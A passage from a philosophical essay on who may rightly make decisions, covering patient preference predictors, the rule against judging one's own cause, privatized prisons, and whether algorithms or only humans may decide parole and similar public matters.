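If a stranger who knows what most people want can do as well as a wife, a computer program might do better than both. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude version. Their rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4 per cent. Both figures are above 68 per cent, probably because the scenarios the researchers could use were easier than the rest. Many of these scenarios also described the patient's prospects only vaguely, so the researchers had to classify them as hopeful or not before applying the rule.

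In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a large language model further on an individual patient's emails, medical records, past treatment choices and answers to questionnaires. The model might then predict that a woman would want tube feeding to continue even though most women like her would refuse it.

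Nobody had finished testing a program of that design when the same group replied to its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). The closest program that had been tested was a simpler machine-learning predictor, built with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland and described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Its average accuracy was 70.6 per cent. Its developers compare this with typical figures for surrogates in earlier studies, but those studies used different people and questions, so the small advantage over the surrogates' 68 per cent is weak evidence that the predictor is more accurate.

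All these figures also measure agreement with what competent people say about hypothetical illnesses. Nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of a patient in a coma, and people may choose differently when the illness is real. This problem affects relatives' and programs' predictions alike, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

### What accuracy leaves out

Critics of these programs often object to how they work, arguing for example that statistics about other people are the wrong kind of evidence or that a machine cannot appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody holds relatives to that standard. If a son correctly reports that his father would refuse a ventilator, doctors do not reject the report just because he cannot explain why.

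Another objection is that the program should not make the decision at all. Shalowitz and colleagues raised this issue themselves, asking whether it matters more which treatment decisions get made or who makes them. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 experienced surrogates for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*. Of these, 21 supported using a predictor, but a main theme was that surrogates should determine how the decision is made. They were willing to take the program's advice but did not want it to replace them.

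Relatives might have this standing because the patient wanted them to have it. A man may prefer his wife to decide even if she will sometimes guess wrongly, perhaps because he trusts her to handle whatever he failed to foresee. If he has appointed her, she decides on his authority, and a program that predicts his wishes more accurately has no more right to decide than a neighbour who does. Patients disagree about whether they want surrogates to decide. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* gives a pooled estimate of 54 per cent in favour, but the uncertainty runs from 17 to 90 per cent, because one of the four studies reported 2 per cent and the others all reported more than 57. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning how often surrogates do not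 know what the patient would want. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 per cent wanted a predictor to be part of the process if they lost capacity, though they could also want a relative to make the final decision.

Alternatively, relatives might have their own claim to decide, whatever the patient wanted, because they share her life and will have to live with the decision. Earp and colleagues point out that such a claim conflicts with the law in many places. It is also hard to see how it could outweigh a clear refusal by the patient. The claim is more plausible where her wishes are unknown. Their paper opens with a woman of 26 in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want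 tube feeding to continue. Suppose a program estimates a 60 per cent chance that she would refuse it. Somebody still has to decide whether 60 per cent is enough to let her die, and a better prediction would not show who that should be. Her family has a reasonable claim to make that decision, and the claim does not depend on how well they can predict her wishes.

But the husband's closeness to her, which gives him standing to decide, is also a concern because it gives him a stake in the result. He may be unable to let her go, he may be exhausted by visiting, or he may stand to inherit her house.

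### Judging one's own cause

John Locke treated this kind of stake as a main reason for having a government. His *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) imagines a "state of nature" in which people have moral rights but no common authority, so each person may judge and punish violations. Locke thought that self-love would make people favour themselves and their friends, and that anger would make them punish others too harshly, which gives them reason to set up a known and impartial judge. He used the same argument against absolute monarchy. A king who answers to nobody judges his own cause in every quarrel with a subject, so submitting to him does not solve the problem.

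Roman law contained the rule that nobody may judge his own cause, which lawyers still cite as *nemo iudex in sua causa*. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, quotes two arguments for it from Thomas Hobbes. The first is that people act for their own benefit, which makes them unfit to arbitrate their own disputes. The second is that even a perfectly fit party should not judge, because fairness gives both sides equal advantages, and if one side may be the judge then so may the other. This argument from equality would still apply to a landowner who always ruled correctly in disputes with his tenants, so it passes the fixed-output test. The argument from bias supports the rule only as a precaution against bad reasoning.

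A court can set aside a judgment because a judge had a stake in the outcome, even without proof that the stake influenced him. *Aetna Life Insurance Co. v. Lavoie* (1986) began with a ruling by the Supreme Court of Alabama, which upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against an insurer by five votes to four. One judge in the majority was suing a different insurer at the time, and the ruling helped to create a precedent in his favour. The Supreme Court of the United States set the judgment aside. It said it did not need to decide whether the judge had been influenced, because the temptation was enough to disqualify him.

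### When the rule gives way

Vermeule calls the rule a "shifty half-truth". He does not deny that self-serving decisions are a danger, but he objects to lawyers reciting the rule as if it settled who should decide, when public institutions routinely break it, often for good reasons.

Sometimes no impartial decider is available. People often defend judicial review by saying that a legislature should not judge the limits of its own power, but a court with the final say judges the limits of its own. Vermeule takes this point from Waldron, who argued that whoever has the last word rules on the acceptability of their own view. If the legislature and the court may each follow their own reading of the constitution, two institutions judge their own powers instead of one.

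In other cases an impartial decider exists but would cost too much or may know too little. Players in the early rounds of a local tennis tournament call their own lines because the organisers cannot afford umpires for every match. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors, charge them and judge the charges, partly because a ban on combining these tasks would have disrupted too many agencies that were working well. An outsider can also threaten the independence of the body it decides for. The framers of the American Constitution let members of Congress set their own pay because they feared that paying the members would give state legislatures control over Congress.

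Vermeule adds that self-interest can be useful when it moves people to act. His most provocative example is a president who pardons himself. Richard Nixon could have spared his successor, Gerald Ford, the unpopular task of pardoning him. But this argument leaves out a drawback that a self-pardon would have had. Take Care's *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* points out that when a president shuts down an investigation of himself, almost nobody who doubted his innocence can come to believe in it, even if he is innocent.

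Vermeule recommends comparing the risks on both sides and looking for other safeguards before moving the decision elsewhere. For example, each house of Congress decides whether to expel its own members, but the framers required a two-thirds vote so that a bare majority could not throw out its opponents. His advice suits people designing institutions, but it is much less helpful to a judge who owns shares in a company whose case is before her when a colleague who owns none could hear it. Replacing her is easy and loses no expertise, so by his method she should usually stand aside.

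He argues that even the core of the rule has exceptions, since American federal judges hear lawsuits about the salaries of all federal judges. They rely on a "rule of necessity", under which no judge is disqualified if all of them would be. Vermeule replies that the courts could refuse to hear such a case, and that the better defence is that these lawsuits protect judges from political retaliation. Either way, the example shows only that the rule can yield when no judge without a stake is available, not that a party may choose to be the judge when someone else could do it.

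### When the affected person has a stake

The rule against judging one's own cause applies to disputes, in which a decision for one side defeats the other's claim. It did not bar Ms B from refusing her ventilator, even though she had a greater stake in the decision than anyone else. No doctor had a right to keep treating her, so her refusal defeated nobody's claim. Her doctors cared about what happened to her, as Ruth's father may care whom Ruth marries, but caring about a decision does not give someone a right that the decision must respect.

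A person's stake in a decision is therefore a reason to leave it to her when it settles only how her own body or life will go. When the decision also settles what somebody else is owed, her stake is a reason to give it to a different decision-maker. Ruth may choose what to plant, but she may not rule on whether her sluice has taken her neighbour's share of the water, although the answer affects her farm just as much.

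One situation can contain decisions of both kinds. Ms B had the right to decide whether to stay on the ventilator, but she and the hospital disagreed about whether she had capacity. If she had ruled on that herself, the only evidence of her capacity would have been her own word, and if the hospital had ruled on it, the doctors would have been judging whether their own treatment of her was lawful. It made sense for a court to decide whether she had capacity and then leave the choice about the ventilator to her. Similarly, a patient with infectious tuberculosis may have the right to refuse the drugs, but she does not get to decide whether she can still teach in a crowded classroom if she refuses them.

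A husband deciding for his unconscious wife is making a decision about her life, so his personal stake in the outcome counts against him, as hers would not if she could decide for herself. If he stands to inherit, a hospital has reason to ask someone else to review his decision. That reason is weaker if she knew about the inheritance and appointed him anyway, because the review is meant to protect her and she can waive it. It still has some weight, since she may not have foreseen how tempted he would be.

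People also disagree about whether a matter is one person's own affair. Suppose Ruth wants to fill in a ditch on her land, and her neighbour says that the ditch drains his field. If he is wrong, she may do as she likes with it. But she cannot settle their dispute about whether he is wrong by declaring that the decision is hers alone.

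## Decisions that only an authorised public body may make

Ruth and her neighbour each have a stake in the ditch, so somebody else has to settle whether it drains his field. Suppose Hale, a retired surveyor who lives up the road, has no stake in the answer and knows more about drainage than any judge in the county. Without asking anyone, he walks the land, correctly concludes that the ditch does drain the field, and chains up Ruth's digger so that she cannot fill in the ditch. On the same evidence, a court would have reached the same conclusion and also stopped her. But Ruth and her neighbour never agreed to accept Hale's ruling, so he was not their arbitrator.

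Hale was neither biased nor mistaken, so if he did wrong, it was because he is a private person and the decision required a public body. Philosophers explain this in several ways, which lead to the same conclusion about Hale but different conclusions about government contractors and computer programs.

### Permission from the people subject to the power

According to Lazar, the problem is that nobody authorised Hale to govern his neighbours. When citizens authorise an official, she has power over them, but they also have power over her, because they gave her the job and can take it away. This restores some equality between them and her, and lets them govern themselves through her. Lazar thinks democratic institutions are part of what equality and self-government are, so Hale cannot provide either one by ruling well.

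Lazar cites Viehoff, who compares citizens to friends. Friends who treat each other as equals do not let one of them get his way because he is richer or stronger. Similarly, citizens who obey a democratic decision prevent their unequal power from determining how they live together.

One objection is that Ruth never authorised the court either, and she may have voted against every politician who did. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks people have a claim not to be anyone's inferior, and that losing a vote does not make a citizen inferior if she had the same opportunity as everyone else to influence the result. On this view, Ruth needs an equal say over the arrangements that produced the court, but she does not need to have consented to it.

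Lazar compares authorisation with consent, because each makes permissible something that would otherwise be wrong. If a woman lends her car to a friend while she is abroad and tells nobody else, a neighbour who sees him driving off has good reason to stop him. The friend needs the keys, or a message from her, to show that she agreed. Citizens can withdraw their authorisation, so they also need to know whether it is still in force. Nobody could check whether the secretly appointed litter constables were authorised, so their orders gave passers-by no reason to obey and bystanders no reason not to intervene. Lazar therefore requires an audit trail that shows which agent made a decision, who authorised that agent, and so on back to the people.

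Almost anyone can be given authority. Even randomly chosen constables would probably have had it if the town had published their names, and a legislature could make Hale its ditch commissioner in the same way. The argument is more restrictive about agents who exceed their authority. Governments often hire companies to turn a statute into software, and Lazar says these companies clearly lack the authority to adapt the law in the process. He makes a similar complaint about online platforms that enforce copyright on behalf of states. To avoid liability, the platforms remove more material than the law requires, and in his view they are rewriting copyright law without permission.

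### Kant's argument against private judgment

Locke wanted a common judge because self-love and anger distort people's judgment, but this is no reason to stop someone as fair-minded as Hale. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that people would need a public authority even if they were all honest and well-meaning.

Kant starts from each person's right to be independent of other people's choices, as far as everyone else can have the same independence. Property complicates this, because Ruth's ownership of her land gives other people duties that they did not choose. General principles of right do not settle exactly where such duties begin and end, such as how wet a field must become before filling in a ditch wrongs the field's owner. Honest people will disagree, and each has as good a claim as the other to act on their own view. If Ruth enforces her view, her neighbour's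 rights depend on her choice, and the same is true in reverse.

Kant concludes that a unilateral will cannot bind other people on such questions. Only a will that unites everyone can do so, and it needs public institutions to make, apply and enforce the law. Hale is impartial, but his will is still a private one, so Ruth has no more reason to be subject to him than to any other private person.

Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, explains why so much depends on the choice between Locke and Kant. A follower of Locke thinks justice and liberty exist independently of the state, which is a tool for securing them. This makes it natural to suppose that a private body could in principle perform any public function, and that the only question is who would do it better. Volokh, himself a Lockean, follows the writers he reviews in calling this the interchangeability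 assumption. Kantians reject it because they think people cannot be free in relation to each other without public institutions.

Kant's argument is strongest when it is unclear what the parties' rights are. If Ruth's ditch plainly drains the field, a Lockean can say that she had no right to fill it in and so lost nothing when Hale stopped her. A Kantian has to reply that Ruth had a right not to be forced to comply except by a public judgment. That reply needs qualifying, because legal systems let private people use force in many situations. Volokh mentions landowners who repel trespassers, citizens who make arrests and shopkeepers who detain suspected thieves. A Kantian can say that public law permits these acts and that a court can review them afterwards. But if public law can license a shopkeeper to detain people, it is not obvious why it could not license a company to run a prison.

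In *The Privatized State* (2020), the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues that contractors who deliver public services have to fill gaps in their instructions, and that in doing so they make rules for the people they serve. Suppose a company runs a benefits office under a law that stops payments to anyone who misses an appointment without good cause. An employee has to decide whether a sick child counts. Cordelli worries that the claimant's rights then depend on a private will, which is the situation Kant thought the state should end, and that a valid contract does not make that will public.

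Civil servants fill gaps too. A civil servant might be just as opinionated as a contractor, and might reach the same view about the sick child for the same reasons. Cordelli therefore needs to explain what makes an official's judgment the public's when a contractor's is not.

### Acting in the public's name

Suppose a judge sentences a robber to a month in jail. Before the police come for him, the shopkeeper he robbed reads about the sentence and locks him in a clean, warm cellar for exactly a month. The robber has lost as much liberty as the judge ordered, but the state has not punished him.

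Dorfman and Harel argue in *The Case Against Privatization* that this is true of private punishment in general. A private person can conform to the state's order, but he does not execute it, because his act is not attributable to the state. They think the point of punishment is to condemn the crime, and a condemnation depends on who issues it. They call punishment an inherently public good, one that only a public agent can provide, and they say the same of war. On their view, the state could not solve the problem by paying the shopkeeper.

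Volokh sets out Dorfman and Harel's account of what makes someone a public agent, from their book *Reclaiming the Public* (2024). On this account, an agent can carry out a task faithfully either by doing what he thinks it requires, in which case the act is his own, however competent he is, or by deferring to the public's judgment instead of his own, in which case the act is the public's. But nobody can defer to the public just by deciding to. Instructions from the state usually leave a lot of discretion, and Dorfman and Harel say that the state has no "ready-made perspective lying out there" for a willing individual to adopt.

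Officials have to work out that perspective together. Dorfman and Harel therefore require them to belong to a community of practice, a group whose members jointly develop a view of what is in the public interest. The practice must also have an "integrative form", meaning that politicians can step in, guide it and change its norms. When both conditions hold, the officials' acts are in a sense the citizens' own. Citizens cannot be blamed or prosecuted for those acts, but they should take some responsibility for them and cannot be indifferent to them.

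Dorfman and Harel apply the same idea to laws with identical content. They argue that a statutory right to marry matters because a majority thinks it does, whereas a constitutional right to marry matters whatever the majority thinks. They conclude that people can have a complaint if the wrong institution protects their rights, even if they can do the same things under both. This passes the fixed-output test, although a sceptic might say that the outputs differ because a statute is easier to repeal than a constitutional right.

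Dorfman and Harel's argument about trains and forestry is milder. In *Against Privatization as Such* (2015), they argue that contracting out erodes shared responsibility and political engagement. Any single contract may be harmless, so comparing costs and benefits one service at a time would miss the damage. Volokh replies that this is a prediction about how citizens behave, and that they offer no evidence for it.

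### The Israeli prison case

In 2004 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed a law allowing a company to build and run an 800-inmate prison near Beersheba for profit. The company's guards would have most of the powers of state prison officers, including the power to use force. A law school's human rights division and a retired senior prison officer challenged the law, and a prisoner later joined them. In *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009), the Supreme Court of Israel held by eight votes to one that the law was unconstitutional, before the prison had taken any inmates.

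The challengers argued that a company would treat inmates worse than the state did. The court thought this concern reasonable but did not rely on it, because worse treatment was not certain and the figures from other countries were ambiguous. It assumed that there was no proof that private prisons necessarily violate inmates' rights more than public ones do. The judges in effect applied the fixed-output test and still found a violation.

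Their main ground was that the legitimacy of taking away someone's liberty depends largely on who takes it away. A court, itself a public body, had sentenced every inmate, but the judges held that a sentence gives the power to imprison, while the people who run a prison deprive an inmate of his liberty every day he is there. The governor's recommendation could also affect when the parole board released him. Force has democratic legitimacy when the state uses it through its own bodies and in the public interest. The judges held that the power to imprison loses much of its legitimacy when it is held by a company that mainly seeks profit. Most of them added that the arrangement violated inmates' dignity by making them a means to that profit.

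Israel's Basic Law on human dignity and liberty allows proportionate limits on rights, so a violation of rights did not by itself make the law invalid. Most of the majority thought the law was mainly meant to save money, and that the saving could not justify the additional harm to inmates' rights. Justice Procaccia thought its main purpose was to relieve overcrowding and improve conditions for prisoners, but she reached the same result. She thought the moral authority to imprison people depends on entrusting it to organs of the state, which represent the people. Justice Levy dissented, saying that the state had only exchanged its powers for powers of supervision, and that the court should have let the prison open before judging it.

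The main ground depends on the company's motive, so it is less clearly about who decides than it first appears. If profit is the problem, a religious charity could perhaps run the prison. Procaccia's ground would rule out the charity, and so would Dorfman and Harel's argument, which also covers non-profit organisations. Volokh objects that the court compared an idealised state with a greedy company. He says some state guards care only about their pay, and former prison officials who want to do a good job might run a private firm. Medina, in a commentary on the judgment, thinks it rests after all on a prediction that the culture of profit-making organisations creates a risk of abuse. He says the court treated this as an axiom and did not look for evidence.

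American courts have treated private prisons very differently. According to Volokh, they agree that inmates of private prisons have the same constitutional rights as inmates of public ones. After that, the company's private status hardly affects their reasoning, except when they decide what remedies an inmate can have.

The case also allows democratic authorisation to be separated from the other arguments, because the Knesset had licensed the company publicly in a detailed statute, and the licence could be traced directly to the voters. If a licence from the people's representatives were enough, the company would have had proper authority. A defender of authorisation could reply that the Basic Law also came from the people's representatives and limited what the Knesset could license. That explains why the court could overrule the Knesset, but not why private imprisonment should fall outside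 the limits.

### Juries, independent agencies and obedient companies

Volokh argues that Dorfman and Harel have not found an objection to private deciders. They concede that a private firm's employees could be public officials in their sense if the firm gave up its own purposes, whether profit or some ideal, and the employees deferred to state officials on everything to do with the task. Dorfman and Harel consider this case far-fetched. Volokh thinks a government could write the necessary terms into a contract, since some company will accept almost any condition for enough money. Conversely, a state agency that takes bribes and ignores the public would count as private under their definition.

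Dorfman and Harel also accept some public bodies that fail their test. Politicians may not direct an independent election commission, so its practice lacks an integrative form, yet they call its members public officials. They argue that the public has chosen to free the commissioners from political control because this better serves the general interest. Volokh replies that if this choice is enough to justify an independent agency, it might also justify a contract with a company.

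Juries are an even harder case for them. Twelve strangers decide whether a driver was negligent, mostly by applying their own views of what is reasonable. They share no continuing practice with other juries, and a politician who tried to guide them would be guilty of jury tampering. Yet few people think a jury's verdict is just the private opinion of twelve people. Lazar's account explains this more easily, because the law limits what jurors may decide and appoints them openly, unlike the secret litter constables.

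Volokh also doubts that anyone can decide in another person's name merely by deferring to her. If a friend buys you a present and tries hard to choose what you would have chosen, he is still the one choosing it. The difficulty grows when there are millions of citizens who want different things. Dorfman and Harel reply that representation need only reach a certain threshold, and that people who disagree about policies may still share a view about procedures. This seems a fair reply to the demand for perfect agreement, but it greatly weakens the claim that citizens are authors of a particular decision.

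The philosopher Joseph Heath is less sympathetic to this approach. In *Debating privatization*, he calls such theories "industrial strength" arguments and thinks reasonable people will judge each privatisation separately, because some went well and others badly. That method is right if only results matter, which a Kantian denies.

### Whether an algorithm's decision can be the public's

Isaac Asimov imagined an America in which a computer questions a single citizen and works out from his answers how everyone would have voted, so no election is needed. Even if the computer never made a mistake, the voters would not have chosen their government. Similarly, even if a program released exactly the prisoners that the public's officials would have released, those releases might not be the public's decisions.

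Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, develop this into an argument against replacing public officials with algorithms. They hold that the value of some decisions depends on who makes them and how, as well as on their quality. Public decisions are of this kind because officials make them in everyone's name. This requires that people be able to discuss and debate the decisions, which must therefore be transparent and open to participation and challenge. Algorithms often fail these conditions, and Dorfman and Harel think the cause is structural, so better technology will not remove it. They conclude that an algorithm's decisions are not genuinely public, and that relying on algorithms distances citizens from decisions they should be able to regard as their own. This is a reason not to replace officials, but the benefits of replacing them might be great enough to outweigh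 it.

The three conditions are mostly about how to decide. An official who hides her reasons and refuses to hear appeals also fails them, and a program that met them would, as far as these conditions go, have made a public decision. The argument can exclude algorithms as deciders only if they fail the conditions by their nature. A critic could reply that programs differ too much for such a general claim, since some are lists of rules in code that anyone can read and challenge.

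*The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (Frost, 2024) gives a better reason to expect the problem to last. Administrators argue with colleagues, criticise each other and deal with elected politicians, and they rely on practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Frost argues that this is how they keep track of the public's many conflicting interests. Machine learning models, which find patterns in data and are not given explicit rules, do not fit into these exchanges. An office that depends on them will therefore be less public even if engineers make the models fair and intelligible. The loss will presumably be smaller where exhausted officials already tick boxes alone, because there is little conversation there for a model to replace.

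Thomas Christiano, a theorist of democracy, makes a parallel argument from publicity, the idea that people need to be able to see that institutions treat them as equals. Courts and agencies largely carry out what the legislature has decided. Citizens can check whether courts and agencies are doing so only if each decision rests on reasons that connect the law with the facts of the case, and those reasons are available to them.

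Machine learning causes problems for both requirements. A model classifies people by their resemblance to earlier cases, but resemblance is often the wrong kind of reason. The police may fine a driver because she was speeding, but not because she drives a sports car and many sports car drivers speed. The reasons may also be impossible to find, because engineers cannot work them out from the millions of numbers inside a model, and the company that sells it may keep its design secret.

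This argument leaves more room for machines than Dorfman and Harel do. If a roadside camera identifies a driver, citizens do not lose an explanation they used to have, because police officers do not explain how they recognise a face either. Even an opaque system can be acceptable if the authority gives public reasons for adopting it and citizens can appeal to a body that does not use such a system. But publicity is a duty about how to decide, so a judge who convicts by tossing a coin breaches it even though she is the right person to give the verdict.

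### A program, a contractor and a statute

Suppose the parole board publishes a rule that it will release every prisoner who has an offer of work and has had no disciplinary report for five years. A program checks the files and prints a release order for Marsh, who qualifies. None of these arguments clearly rules out this program, because the board chose the rule, anyone can read it, politicians can press for a different one, and the program adds no private will. It is more natural to say that the board decided Marsh's case when it wrote the rule than that the program decided it.

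The board may still have had no right to adopt the rule, perhaps because the statute entitles each prisoner to individual consideration. Lazar's example of a rule without authority is Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that averaged people's incomes and sent thousands of them demands to repay benefits. The programmer may also have decided something the board left open, such as whether the five years run from the offence or from the report. If that choice keeps a prisoner in jail, she has made a parole rule without authority. The board can fix this by reading the specification and deciding the point itself.

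If the board hired a company whose staff apply the same rule by hand, Lazar would ask whether the board's licence covers hiring them, which depends partly on the rules about passing a power on inside government. Cordelli's concern shrinks as the instructions become more complete, because the staff have fewer gaps to fill. Dorfman and Harel's concern shrinks too. They say that a willing individual cannot become the state's agent because most tasks are underspecified, but checking a date against a file can be fully specified. No set of instructions, however, can tell a guard exactly how hard to hold a struggling prisoner. The Knesset's law gave the state broad powers to supervise and inspect the prison, and it barred the company's guards from trying inmates for prison offences, but the court still struck it down. Close instruction may therefore be enough for clerical work but not for the use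 of force.

The last possibility is a statute that gives parole decisions to a machine learning model. This arrangement seems to meet Lazar's requirement of a licence but may not meet his requirement of publicity. He compares a community that relies on models it cannot understand to a man who bases every choice on his horoscope. Even if things go well for the man, he is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why. Lazar treats this as a matter of degree, so the statute might give the model some authority, but less than the parole board had.

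Kant's argument is less of an obstacle than it may seem. A model is not a private person with purposes of its own, so one could compare it to a lottery. Legislatures sometimes use lotteries, for instance to choose jurors, and nobody thinks the lottery imposes a private will on the people it picks. A private will can still enter through whoever chooses what the model learns from and which mistakes count as worse. If a company decided that wrongly releasing a prisoner is ten times as bad as wrongly keeping one in jail, then a private will helped determine how long Marsh stays there. The legislature could avoid this by choosing the ratio itself.

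Dorfman and Harel would still object, because on their view a statute cannot make a decision public if citizens have no way to take part in it or challenge it. Their treatment of independent agencies weakens this objection. If the public may free experts from political control because they serve the general interest better that way, it could give the same reason for using a model. Dorfman and Harel can answer that an independent expert still tries to work out what is best for the public, and that her discretion is sometimes the best available way of deferring to it. A model that predicts reoffending only estimates a probability, and someone must already have decided that the public should keep people in prison on that basis.

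## Whether some decisions must be made by a human being

Suppose the legislature gives parole decisions to a program. It publishes the statute, decides for itself how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, and lets prisoners see and answer the evidence against them. Suppose also that the program would decide a thousand files exactly as the old board would have. It refuses Marsh's application and gives him two pages that state its real grounds in words he can follow. If he still has a complaint, it is that no human being decided his case.

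Many governments have adopted guidelines that would support Marsh. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed review of important automated decisions by a person with the final say. Their endorsement does not show that people have a moral right to a human decision, or what that right would require. In the lecture *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Tasioulas (2023) says such a right could impose three duties: to let people opt out of an automated procedure, to let them appeal from it to a human, or not to use it on them at all. Marsh could waive the first two duties but not the third, which would apply whatever he preferred.

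Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that this right must mean a human judgment made after the machine has assessed the particular person. People choose a program's goals and the data it learns from, so almost every existing program would satisfy the right if any human involvement were enough. On this reading, Marsh's complaint stands even if the engineers thought carefully about prisoners like him.

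### Complaints that a better program would answer

Several common objections to letting machines decide no longer apply once the program is as accurate and as well explained as the board. One is Tasioulas's first ground for the right, which he calls explainability. He describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture, and a system called Lex Machina that predicts the outcome of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, from details such as the names of the judges and law firms. Both can be correct, but neither produces grounds that would justify a ruling. A program that ruled on proper legal grounds, and could show that it had, would meet the objection, so explainability is a demand about how to decide.

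In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka objects that a model would judge a person by their postcode and by what usually happens to people who resemble them, when they deserve a judgment about their own case. She says probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". That is too strong, since a patient learns something useful when a surgeon tells her that nine in ten people survive an operation. The board's psychologist also relied on how similar prisoners had behaved. If the program left out something peculiar to Marsh, the remedy is to include it.

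Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. One conscientious person found the error. The story makes a strong case for letting people correct their files, but the complaint is about a wrong result, which a second program might have corrected. Huq's reply, that human review can also add errors, is about accuracy too. After 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, and differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places.

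The need for explanation may not be a reason to prefer human judges. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) argues that judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do even when they know all the facts, which she calls normative uncertainty. A judge who responds to it rationally will often not give what Cox calls an aligned explanation, in which the reasons offered to justify a decision are also the reasons that produced it.

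Suppose, for example, that a judge thinks it 60 per cent likely that the parole statute, properly understood, requires her to refuse Marsh parole, and 40 per cent likely that it requires her to release him. She also thinks that wrongly holding him would be five times as bad as wrongly releasing him. If wrongly releasing him counts as a harm of 1, refusing has an expected harm of 0.4 × 5 = 2, and releasing has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. She releases him, and writes a judgment defending the reading of the statute that she thinks is probably mistaken. She has concealed no prejudice, and she may have acted well, but Marsh cannot learn from the judgment how she reached her decision. She could publish the calculation instead, though judges rarely do. So matching a conscientious judge's explanations would require less of a program than its critics tend to suppose.

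### Someone to bear the weight

Susienka intends her main argument to hold under these assumptions, and says it would apply even if human experts agreed with every decision an AI system made. It starts from what Darwall calls recognition respect, which people owe to every moral agent. When a court sends someone to prison for life, this respect requires a person to understand what the sentence will mean for that particular life, endorse it and take responsibility for it. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight". A model can recommend a sentence but cannot take responsibility for imposing it on this defendant, and an official who only reads out the recommendation has not taken responsibility either.

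Susienka's worry applies even when the machine has made no mistake and there is nothing to blame anyone for. This distinguishes it from the "responsibility gap" that philosophers often worry about, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

Her argument implies that a particular person must make the decision. A doctor owes duties of care to her own patients, and a judge owes duties of justice to the defendants in his courtroom, so a passer-by could not discharge the judge's duty for him, however much he agonised over the sentence. The point is more convincing for a doctor who has treated someone for ten years than for a judge, who usually meets the defendant for the first time in court.

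Susienka doubts that a machine will ever be a moral agent, because AI lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. She adds that even a machine able to bear the weight of a decision would lack the obligations that human beings have to one another. This second claim is hard to reconcile with her emphasis on roles. A newly appointed judge acquires duties to defendants by taking office, and if a machine could understand and accept such duties, it is not obvious why it would not acquire them in the same way. She would have to say that a judge must also be able to suffer what defendants suffer, which is a different argument.

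A board member might read Marsh's file between two phone calls, feel nothing, and refuse him parole for good reasons. On Susienka's account, nobody has then borne the weight of the decision, so Marsh has much the same complaint as he has against the program. She accepts this, and considers it a failing in people if such decisions leave them unmoved. But then the basic duty is about how decisions are made, since it requires the decider to appreciate what is at stake for the person. A duty about who decides follows from it, because some agents can never decide in that way. This second duty still has some force, because a legislature that hands parole to a program guarantees that nobody will bear the weight, while board members fail to bear it only some of the time. Tasioulas similarly says that his argument rests partly on qualities that people can intelligibly hope for from human deciders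 but not from AI.

Susienka also thinks that handing over serious decisions damages the people who do it. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracy needs citizens with a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh law on the man in front of her has a reason to ask whether the law should exist, and if no person ever has to impose it, fewer people will ask. Her argument depends on a prediction about the effects of many decisions over many years, for which she offers reasons but no measurements. It supports a complaint by the public more than one by Marsh. Tasioulas likewise suggests that the right may partly be a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for humans, though each society would have some freedom to choose which ones.

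### Moral judgment and the right reasons

Susienka draws on *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper about autonomous weapons by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser. They hold that moral judgment requires at least one of these abilities: reaching reflective equilibrium (revising principles and particular judgments until they fit together), perceiving certain facts as moral considerations, moral imagination, or having moral experiences that feel a certain way. They think machines cannot have any of these, even in principle. This claim is easiest to defend for felt experience and much harder to defend for reflective equilibrium, because revising beliefs does not obviously require feelings.

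The worry that a machine without moral judgment will choose badly is about accuracy, so it does not apply to the parole program, which is assumed to choose as well as the board. Purves and his colleagues have a second argument, which applies even to a machine that chooses as well as good people or better. They say such a machine would still not be making its choices for the right reasons.

Acting for the wrong reasons can wrong someone. If a board member votes against Marsh because she dislikes his face, he has a complaint even if the file would have justified her vote. The program has no such motive. It is perhaps more like a coin, which has no motives at all, and most people think a judge should not decide by tossing a coin, but the program differs from a coin in responding to all the evidence. It lacks only concern for Marsh and for justice. People who already think a decision-maker must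 care will find this decisive, but the comparison gives others no reason to agree.

Any morally competent person who acted for the right reasons, including the clerk, would meet this argument's requirement. So would a machine that was a moral agent, if Purves and his colleagues are wrong to think that no machine can be one.

### Answering for a sentence

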